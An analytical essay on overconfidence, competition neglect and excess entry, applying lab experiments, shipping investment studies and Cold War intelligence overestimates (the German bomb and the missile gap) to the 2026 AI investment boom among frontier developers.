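The original experiment has not held up well. Six of its eight sessions consisted only of men, so Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the game with equal numbers of men and women. They first stayed close to the original design, with 118 people in New Zealand. They then ran a version with 112 people in the Czech Republic that measured skill by having people add numbers, a task on which men and women usually do equally well.

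The table shows how much lower average total profit was when rank depended on skill than when it was random. The Czech amounts are converted at ten crowns to the dollar, the rate the experimenters used to scale the prizes.

| Experiment | Ordinary recruitment | Volunteers who knew that skill would count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $8.96 | $27.09 |
| New Zealand | $1.46 | $4.79 |
| Czech Republic | $5.00 | $0.63 |

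All the differences in the two replications run in the same direction as in the original experiment, but they are small, and neither replication found a statistically significant effect of skill across all its sessions. When Danková and Servátka left out the two New Zealand sessions that used mazes, the results from the remaining six weakly supported the original finding.

The larger effect among volunteers disappeared. In New Zealand, volunteers entered in 38% of their decisions across random and skill rounds, compared with 44% for people recruited in the ordinary way. The gap came from the women, who entered much less often when they had volunteered for a quiz on sports and current events. These women also scored lower on the quiz than the male volunteers. In the Czech Republic, volunteers entered slightly more often than others, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

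The replications do not rule out reference-group neglect, because the volunteers were no better at the tasks than the other participants and so had no stronger group of competitors to overlook. Camerer and Lovallo did not report their players' scores, so it is unclear whether their volunteers were any better either. If they were not, the volunteers simply overestimated themselves relative to people in general.

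In an earlier version of the paper, Danková and Servátka (2018) suggested other reasons for the different results. The replication took place about 20 years after the original and in another country, where they thought students might be shyer than Americans. Small differences in recruitment or in the quiz could also have mattered. An effect that depends on such details is a weak basis for predictions about large companies. The effect of difficulty has more support because it appeared in several experiments, though Moore and his collaborators did much of that work.

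### Other reasons to enter

When many entrants fail, they may not have misjudged anything. Some markets resemble lotteries, with a small chance of a very large prize. Suppose a venture costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of returning $20 million. On average it makes a profit of $1 million, so a company that can afford the loss has good reason to try. If ten companies each try such a venture in separate markets, about nine will fail even though all ten were right to enter.

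The prizes cannot explain why Camerer and Lovallo's players entered more often when their rank depended on skill, because the prizes were the same in the rounds where rank was random. Real industries have no random rounds for comparison, so a high failure rate there is weak evidence of bias.

Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, object to the experiment itself. They point out that people know their own skill only roughly, so some who overrate themselves enter a market and fail, while some who underrate themselves stay out of one where they would have succeeded. Only the failures are visible, so everyone can look overconfident even when people's errors are random.

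Hogarth and Karelaia simulated a market in which only the most skilled 16% of entrepreneurs could succeed. Even when the entrepreneurs greatly underestimated themselves on average, 22% of those who entered failed. They therefore argue that higher entry in the skill rounds does not prove overconfidence, because a player with some idea of her skill may have a reason to enter that she lacks when the ranks are random.

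The objection is stronger against evidence from high failure rates than against evidence from the volunteers' losses. In Hogarth and Karelaia's model, people with unbiased estimates enter only when they can expect to gain, so entrants as a group should not lose money, even though many fail. Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers lost a combined average of $13.13 per skill round, even though they had forecast the number of entrants fairly accurately.

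Another explanation, from Grieco and Hogarth, is that people like to bet on their own competence even when they don't overrate it. Before they learned their scores, the students in Barcelona bet on themselves in 47% of their choices. A control group chose between the same gambles, but was told only that the odds of the gamble matching the students' bet on themselves were unknown, and took it 33% of the time. Students who overestimated their test scores were not significantly more likely to bet on themselves.

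However, that comparison concerns the students' estimates of their own scores, and Cain and colleagues found that people's choices depend on how they think they compare with others. When asked later about their rank, the students gave answers that implied an average 58% chance of winning the bet on themselves. This estimate was accurate, because some of the weaker students had left before the gambles, but it also gave the students a good reason to prefer that bet to one with a 50% chance. The evidence for a taste for competence is therefore suggestive at best. If the taste is real, some founders may go ahead knowing their odds are poor because they want to do the work.

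### Hard problems and past winners

These experiments support conflicting predictions about AI. Building a frontier model is very difficult, and people usually place themselves too low on difficult tasks. But the companies that attempt it have chosen to do so, often after winning elsewhere. Google, Meta and SpaceX had each beaten strong rivals in another industry, and if Camerer and Lovallo are right about winners, that history should make them overconfident. Cain and colleagues note that difficulty and self-selection have opposite effects on hard tasks and can sometimes cancel out. Difficulty may have only a weak effect on past winners, who, like the people in Protte's experiment, may call a task hard and still expect to do well at it.

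When Cain and colleagues ran a hard contest, too few people entered, and those who did thought they were better than average. If frontier AI is similar, its difficulty may discourage some companies that could have competed, while those that enter overestimate their chances against each other. A developer could be right that it is better at building AI than almost any other company and still overrate itself against its four or five main competitors.

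No one knows how the two effects balance among AI developers. One way to find out would be to ask each developer privately to estimate its chance of having the best model a year from now. If the estimates added up to much more than 100%, the developers would be overplacing themselves as a group. A total below 100% would be harder to interpret, because some developers might expect a newcomer to win.

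## The AI investment boom and the number of frontier developers

Players in the laboratory entry game could only enter or stay out, but an AI company also chooses how much to invest. AI could therefore become overcrowded because too many developers compete, or because a few of them spend too much.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects, such as data centres and chips, in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that this was 84% more than a year earlier. The table gives the companies' spending and their plans in billions of dollars. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate.

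| Company | Spent, July to September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |

All four raised their plans during the year, although Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the combined total will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

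These figures are an imperfect measure of competition between frontier developers. About a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter was outside its cloud division. Only Google and Meta own any of the five American developers, while Amazon and Microsoft build much of their capacity to rent to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The spending has cut the companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. A company can still be profitable when this happens, because it pays for a data centre at the start and earns money from it for years.

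New developers have also entered. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. Each company raised about $2 billion in a single 2025 funding round, before it had a product to sell.

Other developers have left the field or merged without going bankrupt, so a count of bankruptcies would not include them. Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection AI in March 2024, less than a year after Inflection had raised $1.3 billion. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, another developer, that June. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

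Such examples cannot show whether there has been excess entry. That would require knowing how many developers the market can profitably support, which nobody can know while demand and costs are changing so quickly.

### What executives say

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that AI was "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said, "We can fund this plan." He predicted that Amazon's cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, citing Amazon's innovation, its new products, its customers' wishes and the capacity it was adding. None of these reasons concerned the capacity Microsoft and Google were adding, but an executive presenting results to shareholders would naturally talk about his own company.

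Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Investors were less sure about some other big technology companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after reporting its results, and Amazon's shares fell by about 7%.

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, has questioned whether the industry as a whole can earn back its investment. According to Invezz, he calculated that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with the latest chips costs about $80 billion, so the nearly 100 gigawatts that companies are discussing would cost about $8 trillion. Paying for that capital would take about $800 billion of profit a year, which is more than Alphabet's annual revenue. But companies may not build everything they discuss, and Krishna was judging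 other people's investments.

Executives' public statements therefore fit a familiar pattern of confidence in one's own business and doubt about others'. But Jassy and Hood were talking about demand, and neither estimated the chance of beating a rival. There are also signs of doubt inside the industry. In June 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI was considering delaying its stock market listing, partly because investors might not be eager to buy its shares.

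### Competition neglect in shipping

An investor can be right about demand and still lose money by forgetting that others have noticed it too. Economists call this competition neglect. Joe Roth, a former chairman of Walt Disney Studios, blamed hubris when asked why so many expensive films open on the same weekend. He said that studios "only think about" their own business, and that each knows it has good story and marketing departments but forgets that the others are thinking the same way.

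The best-known evidence from a real industry comes from Greenwood and Hanson's *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2013), which studies the ships that carry dry cargo such as grain and coal. When demand rises, each ship earns more and owners order new ones. Once those ships arrive, they compete for the same cargo and earnings fall again.

An owner who foresaw this would pay only a little more for a ship in a boom, since the high earnings would not last. Yet Greenwood and Hanson found that second-hand ship prices rose far too much in good times. Heavy investment followed high earnings, and buyers then earned low returns.

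Neglecting competitors can cause this. Suppose that 100 identical shipowners see earnings rise to $4 million a year per ship. Every 100 ships added to the fleet lowers earnings per ship by $1 million a year, and an owner needs $2 million a year to cover the cost of a new ship, so there is room for 200 more ships, or two for each owner.

Now suppose that each owner expects the others to order only half as many ships as it does. It can order four, expecting the others to order two each and earnings to settle at $2 million. But all 100 owners reason this way, so they order 400 ships and earnings fall to zero, even though every owner was right about demand and its own ships.

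Greenwood and Hanson found a second error, unrelated to rivals. Owners expected changes in demand to last longer than they did. The model fit the data only when it included both errors. In the published version, *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), they estimate that even modest errors can produce very large swings in prices and investment. But they inferred owners' beliefs from what the owners paid and ordered, rather than asking them.

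### From one industry to a whole economy

L’Huillier, Lopez and Singh (2025), in *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, put the same error into a standard model of an economy. In their model, each firm estimates how much firms in general are investing as follows:

perceived investment = ω × own investment + (1 − ω) × normal investment

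The parameter ω measures how well a firm understands that others will respond as it does. All firms in the model are identical, so a firm with an ω of 1 correctly estimates the others' investment, while a firm with an ω of 0 thinks that no other firm has reacted to the good news. If normal investment is 100, every firm is investing 160 and ω is one half, each firm believes that average investment is 130.

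Firms expect too little competition, so they overestimate their returns and invest too much after good news. They can see how much capital exists at any moment but underestimate how fast it will grow. As the extra capital appears, they correct their mistake, and investment falls below its efficient level. Share prices also rise too far during the boom, and later returns are low. L'Huillier and colleagues report that these returns are about as predictable in the model as in real data.

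The model shows that competition neglect could produce booms and busts, but it does not test whether firms neglect their competitors, because it assumes that they do. It also allows firms to pay to understand their competitors better. If firms neglected their competitors mainly because this information is expensive, a company investing $200 billion a year should do so much less than a small shipowner.

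### Slow feedback

Competition neglect should be hardest to correct when new capacity takes a long time to arrive. L'Huillier and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that such errors are common when feedback is delayed. A shipyard may need two years to deliver a ship. During that time, high earnings seem to confirm the owner's decision to order it, but any ships that rivals ordered have not yet joined the fleet either.

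AI infrastructure has similar delays. Meta will begin paying to lease new data centres in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029, according to Fitzgerald. At the end of September 2026, Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Hood's remark that demand exceeded supply shows that Microsoft could have filled more data centres in October 2026, but it gives little indication of whether customers will fill all the data centres that Microsoft and its rivals are building for 2028.

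In other ways, AI companies should find the error easier to avoid. A shipowner has many competitors, whereas Amazon has a few large ones that publish their spending plans every quarter. A surplus of AI hardware would also disappear sooner than a surplus of ships. Google expects its servers to last about six years, while a cargo ship can sail for more than twenty.

### Spending too much without misjudging anyone

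Companies can also overspend when their beliefs are accurate. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI as a contest for a few dominant positions. A company that invests more improves its own chance of getting one, partly by reducing its rivals' chances. It counts its own gain but ignores the loss to its rivals, which economists call a contest externality, so every company invests more than would be best for society.

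A much simpler textbook contest shows how this works. Suppose that five equally good companies compete for a prize worth $1,000 billion, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each will spend $160 billion for a 20% chance, which is worth $200 billion, so it expects a profit of $40 billion.

If all five companies spent half as much, their chances would not change and each would save $80 billion. But if only one cut its spending to $80 billion, its chance would fall from 20% to 11%, which would cost it $89 billion, more than the $80 billion it saved. So each keeps spending, even though all five understand the situation perfectly.

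Adding competition neglect makes the overspending worse. The right-hand column below shows the results if each company expects its rivals to spend half as much as they really will. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Accurate beliefs | Rivals' spending underestimated by half |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by each company | 160 | 222 |
| Chance of winning that each expects | 20% | 33% |
| True chance of winning | 20% | 20% |
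| Profit that each expects | 40 | 111 |
| True average profit | 40 | −22 |

The five companies on the right estimate their own chances of winning at figures that add up to 167%, and together they spend more than the prize is worth. The companies on the left waste a great deal of money but can still expect a profit.

The same contest can show when there are too many developers. Suppose building a laboratory costs another $30 billion before the contest begins. Five companies would still expect to make $10 billion each, but if a sixth joined, each of the six would expect to lose about $2 billion. A sixth company with accurate beliefs would enter only if it was better than the others, but one that wrongly thought it was better would also enter.

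*The AI investment race* uses company accounts and disclosed deals to estimate how much companies overinvest. Under its conservative baseline, they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, meaning the amount that would be best for society. The figure rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer additional sales. A company can overinvest by this measure and still be acting in its own interest.

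In the model, larger booms lead to deeper busts if revenue disappoints. Companies that rushed to invest early with borrowed money may have to sell their hardware. Because the hardware has few other uses, its price then collapses and everyone's losses grow. Cloud companies also own stakes in AI laboratories that are their customers, so trouble at one firm can spread to others.

This account does not require companies to misjudge themselves or their rivals. *The AI investment race* draws on theories of contests, innovation and financial crises, but contest externalities are enough to explain its result. The BIS used a similar approach in its annual report. In Fortune's (2026) description of the BIS analysis, competition reduces the industry's total payoff after investment costs and could make it negative in adverse scenarios. A loss in such a scenario would not mean that the investment was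 a mistake.

Even an expected loss would not prove that a company had made a mistake. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Racing can still make sense if a rival would otherwise get there first.

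Google may face a milder version of the same choice. Its search business brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, and some investors fear that AI will replace it. Google could rationally spend more on AI than its AI business is worth by itself if it expected to lose much of its search revenue by staying out.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make companies hold back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies that each decide whether to release an AI system now or later. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, but if the system proves unsafe, the company has to withdraw it and pay for some of the harm. A company that waits can test its system privately and watch what happens to its rival.

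The rival's experience is useful because the two systems are similar. If one turns out to be safe, the other probably is too. Each company would therefore like the other to take the risk of releasing early, and sometimes neither does, although they would earn more in total if both did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but by "entry" they mean an existing company releasing a system early.

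As the risk rises, the companies in the model go from releasing too early to releasing too little, and then to a point where neither releases early and neither should. A stronger first-mover advantage makes early release more likely. So does greater similarity between the systems, because a company with a safe system is then more likely to face a rival whose system is also safe, and releasing first gives it an edge over that rival.

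A company's beliefs about its rival can also be self-fulfilling. In some cases, both companies will wait if each expects the other to wait, but both will release early if each expects the other to release early. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. A company that wrongly believed its rival was about to release could start such a race, and the rival's response would seem to confirm that belief.

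The same incentive might keep some companies from building frontier models at all. If latecomers can learn cheaply from the leaders' successes and failures, a company might do better to let others pay for the first attempt. A small number of developers would then not show that other companies lacked confidence.

### What companies believe about their peers

The best direct evidence on what companies believe comes from firms that use AI and robots rather than develop them. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment added to a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 Italian firms. Managers estimated what share of their competitors had adopted these technologies. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figures for firms of similar size in the same industry, and asked all the firms about their plans.

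On average, the firms' estimates were 24.6 percentage points too low. Firms that learned the true figures raised their forecasts of competitors' future adoption, and those with the largest errors changed their forecasts most. The researchers consider this consistent with sensible learning from new information. The firms may therefore have erred because competitors' businesses are hard to observe, rather than because they habitually ignore competitors.

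Correcting the error made the firms want to invest more. The share planning to use robots was 6.7 percentage points, or about 18%, higher than among firms that had not received the figures. A shipowner who learned that rivals were ordering more ships would have reason to order fewer, because the new ships would lower everyone's earnings. The firms considering robots seem to have worried about falling behind, or to have concluded that robots must be useful if so many others had bought them. Underestimating rivals' investment can therefore cause too much investment in one industry and too little in another.

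The information had no significant effect on plans to use AI, though the study could have missed a modest effect. *Competing in the Dark*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, notes that about half of the firms already planned to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. Many firms were also still experimenting with AI, so a competitor's adoption may have given them little evidence of whether it was worth the money.

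A larger follow-up, *Innovation without Borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), did find an effect for AI in an experiment with 3,300 firms in twelve European Union countries. When a firm expected one percentage point more of the similar firms in its own country to invest in AI, its own expected rate of investment rose by 0.57 percentage points. Expectations about foreign firms had no significant effect.

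It is unclear whether frontier developers would invest more or less after learning that a rival is building more data centres. They might cut their own plans because they expect lower prices, or expand them because they fear losing the race. In the textbook contest with five equal companies, one that had greatly underestimated its rivals' spending would cut back after learning the true amount. Developers also watch one another more closely than most Italian manufacturers do, so they may have less to learn.

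### Telling misplaced confidence from a gamble

So far, the case that misplaced confidence explains the AI boom is weak. The companies are spending enormous sums, and may well be spending more than is good for society, but the BIS model explains this without assuming that they misjudge their rivals. *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill*, an Economist article republished by The Nightly, similarly argues that investors know they may be backing the wrong model, but that spending cautiously may be no better than spending nothing if the first company to succeed takes the prize.

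Developers' prior beliefs would be more informative than the number of developers that fail. Companies that neglect their competitors should consistently underestimate how much those competitors will spend. Researchers could test this by comparing the companies' internal forecasts with what their competitors later spent.

Developers could forecast spending accurately and still be overconfident. The players in Camerer and Lovallo's entry game predicted the number of entrants well but still lost money, apparently because they overrated themselves. A better test would also ask each developer to predict its share of the industry's revenue in a given year, such as 2028. If the predicted shares added up to more than 100%, at least one developer would have overestimated its share, even if several companies prospered.

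Each developer should also predict the industry's total revenue. If developers predicted reasonable shares but far too high a total, they would have misjudged demand for AI rather than their position relative to one another. The shipowners Greenwood and Hanson studied seem to have made both mistakes, and an investor looking only at the resulting losses could not tell the two mistakes apart.

The ways companies protect themselves against losing are another clue to how seriously they take that possibility. A company that knows it may lose has reason to buy stakes in its rivals, sign contracts it can cancel and build data centres it could rent to the winner. Some cloud companies do own stakes in AI laboratories that compete with their own, which suggests that they think they could lose. But these investments also help the laboratories pay for cloud services, so a company might make them even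 if it felt certain of winning.

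## The German atomic bomb and the missile gap

Competitors can also overrate their rivals. During the Second World War, American scientists feared that Germany was racing them to an atomic bomb. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not appear on schedule. Detailed evidence about both programs emerged later, so historians can compare these beliefs with the facts.

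### The race against a German bomb

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier, feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a weapon. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. The letter warned that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

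The scientists knew that Germany had excellent physicists, a head start and some uranium, but they guessed the rest rather than drawing on an intelligence estimate. In October 1941, Roosevelt approved the atomic programme that became the Manhattan Project. In 1944 the project took up 0.4% of US economic output.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, the global risk researchers Belfield and Ruhl (2022) write that Germany had a research programme, but Hitler decided against a comparable effort in June 1942. German physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers for other weapons. American scientists achieved their first chain reaction six months after Hitler's decision.

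The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German bomb project to deter. No other scientist resigned for that reason. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan that August.

### From missing bombers to missing missiles

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 long-range Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed the Soviets had built about twice as many as they showed. By 1956, the intelligence agencies jointly predicted the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Joan Bird and John Bird.

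The prediction assumed that the Moscow factory made Bisons in batches of ten. But CIA economists who studied photographs of the planes saw tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, and none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making batches of five, so production was about half what the Air Force thought. The Air Force resisted this conclusion. According to earlier American studies, the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit the targets the Air Force assumed they wanted to hit, and a smaller fleet did not fit that assumption.

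In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The agencies replaced their forecast of 500 bombers with one of 500 ICBMs. Kaplan writes that Air Force Intelligence essentially changed the weapon and kept the number. In a 1968 review, included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), CIA analyst Howard Stoertz concluded that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects. He noted that the December 1957 forecast allowed for 500 missiles as early as mid-1960.

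The agencies had lowered their forecasts by February 1960, when they began to predict the number of launchers. The table compares these predictions with the numbers analysts later established.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force's forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

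The joint forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The United States had about 40 ICBMs ready to fire that year, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

### What the analysts could see

American analysts detected almost all of the missile's successful test flights, from which they could work out its range and the weight of its warhead. But they knew very little about how many missiles the Soviets had put into service. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. President Eisenhower had halted the flights for 16 months to avoid provoking the Soviets, and the flights ended for good when the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

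Sherman Kent, who oversaw the joint estimates, admitted in a draft note of February 1961 that the evidence on numbers was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the weapon was too important for the agencies to stay silent.

There were signs that the Soviet force was small. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but they had completed only 25 by August. A CIA analyst used information from American contractors to calculate that deploying 500 missiles on the predicted schedule could require as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any trace of such an effort.

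The estimators reasoned that a lack of evidence for launchers did not prove there were none. That was sensible for a few hidden sites, but less convincing for half a million workers, who would be much harder to hide.

The Soviets probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The first model was huge, needed elaborate support facilities and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hid the small deployment by boasting of mass production. Greg Thielmann reports in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that Khrushchev told his son the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

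Better information soon exposed the bluff. In August 1960, the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In 1961, the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky told the CIA and the British that the missile programme was mostly talk.

That September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has since published. Belfield and Ruhl write that the 1961 estimate was exactly four. They follow a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force. Four is correct for mid-1961, but the figure comes from later analysis. Once they had good photographs, the agencies could also forecast quite well. In the new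 estimate they predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and there turned out to be 91.

The Air Force still disagreed, putting the mid-1961 total at about 50. Roswell Gilpatric, a senior defence official, announced America's superiority in October 1961. The United States kept building anyway and had more than a thousand ICBMs by the late 1960s.

### Who gained from a large estimate

The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and a large Soviet force would help justify them. Its supporters had their own interests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of the American Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington hoped to become president and welcomed a chance to attack Eisenhower's defence policy. John F. Kennedy also campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

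The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had reason to make low estimates. In August 1960, they predicted about 50 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, while the Air Force predicted about 200. Their forecast was much closer but still more than ten times too high. Institutional interest helps explain why the agencies disagreed, but it does not fully explain why they all overestimated.

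Secrecy made the error harder to correct. Outsiders could not check the evidence, while politicians and journalists received selective leaks. Within the government, the Air Force did not share its list of suspected launch sites until other agencies demanded to see it. When a joint committee checked about 95 possible locations in 1960, it could not confirm any ICBM sites apart from the test range.

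### Why they overestimated the rival

Americans in the late 1950s wrongly thought they were falling behind. In the terms used for the quiz experiments, they underplaced themselves. Simple overconfidence would have produced the opposite mistake, because a country that overrates itself should expect to be ahead.

Self-focus can cause underplacement when a task is hard, and building an ICBM was hard for both the United States and the Soviet Union. American rockets failed in public, while Soviet failures were mostly hidden. In January 1960, Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told senators that about a fifth of Soviet tests failed after launch, but that the agency did not know how many failed before launch. That October, a new Soviet missile exploded at its test site, killing or injuring hundreds of people, and the Soviet press never mentioned it.

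On Moore and Healy's account, a country that sees its own failures more clearly than its rival's could sensibly conclude that it is behind. But nobody measured whether American officials reasoned this way about missiles.

Another kind of self-focus is to assume that a rival wants what you want. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) argues that American analysts expected the Soviets to build a large bomber fleet because the United States had one, although the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing. Soviet leaders may have made a similar mistake in the 1970s. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme, but the Soviets believed the United States would cheat on a new treaty banning such weapons, so they secretly built the largest such programme in history.

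Projection explains the missile forecasts less easily. In 1957, the United States planned to have only 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961, so copying this schedule would have led analysts to predict far fewer than 500 Soviet missiles. The analysts seem instead to have projected their ideas about strategy, by working out what an attacker would need and assuming that the Soviets would build it.

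Caution is a third possibility, and it does not require a biased estimate. Suppose that a government sees a 10% chance that a rival is building a terrible new weapon. Facing that weapon without an answer would cost the government 50 times as much as a programme to match it. If the programme would prevent the loss, it is worth five times what it costs:

expected loss avoided = 0.1 × 50 = 5

The government can therefore be right to start the programme while believing that the rival is probably not building a weapon. But caution does not justify raising the estimated probability from 10% to 40%. If analysts inflate the probability to be safe, and ministers then allow for how terrible the weapon would be, the government has counted the same danger twice.

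Thielmann points out that the early forecasts described how many missiles the Soviets could build, while critics in the public debate compared those figures with how many the United States planned to build. That made a gap look likely when it was only possible. But the February 1960 forecast was meant to describe the probable Soviet force, and it was still far too high. Caution is a good defence of many American decisions in this period, but not of the estimates.

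### From individuals to governments

A large survey of security officials suggests that overconfidence is another reason for inflated estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 officials from over 40 NATO members and partners, most of whom were taking courses at military colleges. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time.

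Friedman also gave different officials opposite versions of the same question. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged 110% across 280 questions and exceeded 100% on 244 of them. Officials tended to overestimate the chance that whichever statement they were shown was true.

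This resembles focalism, which could produce opposite errors about a rival, depending on the question. An official asked whether the Soviets will have 500 missiles may overestimate the chance that they will, and a general asked whether his own side will win a war may overestimate its chance of winning. Friedman likewise suggests that a single bias contributes both to inflated threats and to wars that each side expects to win.

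Experiments with simulated wars show the second of these errors. In 2006, Dominic Johnson and colleagues had volunteers play the leaders of rival countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, each player predicted their rank among all the players. On average, they placed themselves above the middle, and the most overconfident players were the most likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. However, the volunteers were judging their own skill in an unfamiliar game and had no intelligence reports or advisers.

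Government advisers may not remove the error. Johnson and colleagues (2011) say in *Fortune Favours the Bold* that individual overconfidence seems to grow worse in groups, organisations and states. Friedman considers the evidence mixed, because groups with varied views can correct their members' mistakes, while like-minded groups can become more extreme. He cites a study of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. His own survey measured quick intuitions, so it may exaggerate the errors in finished intelligence reports.

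The missile estimates drew on many people, some of whom disagreed. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, the agencies discussed most of the evidence together, and the estimate of August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes. Yet even the CIA economists who had corrected the bomber estimate shared the belief that the Soviets wanted a force large enough to cripple the United States. Tail numbers and satellite photographs did more to correct the estimates than extra opinions.

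A little training may also help. Before some officials took the survey, Friedman had them spend about two minutes reading that their predecessors had been far too certain. Their answers became significantly more accurate, mainly because they were less sure of themselves. He could not test whether the improvement lasted.

### Rivals who were real

Americans have also underestimated a rival. Secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb, which it tested in August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected.

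The race to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb was also real. When President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop one, Soviet physicists had been working on theirs since at least 1948, so Americans would have been wrong to assume that the Soviets were not trying. The Americans tested a full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its power from fusion in August 1953, and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

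In 1961, the Soviet missile threat to Western Europe was real. The September estimate that dismissed the ICBM gap also counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. It said the Soviets apparently wanted more of these than American analysts had supposed.

The Soviet Union did eventually build a large ICBM force. A declassified American estimate published by The Black Vault, an online archive, put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 1,527 in October 1972. This does not vindicate the 1957 forecasts, which were about the early 1960s, and the Soviets may have been responding partly to America's own build-up. Pavel Podvig concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States still seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do in the 1970s, when there were real missiles to count.

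### Belfield, Ruhl and the lesson for AI

In 2022, before writing the article with Ruhl, Belfield used the German bomb and the missile gap to warn people who worry about the dangers of AI. He feared that they would come to believe an unscrupulous rival might build AGI first, and might then support an American crash programme, as Szilard and Ellsberg had supported earlier ones. If the rival was not racing, the programme would mainly produce a dangerous technology sooner, before anyone had made it safe. Belfield advised them to check that there really was a race, to be wary of secrecy and not to give up their influence as experts too easily.

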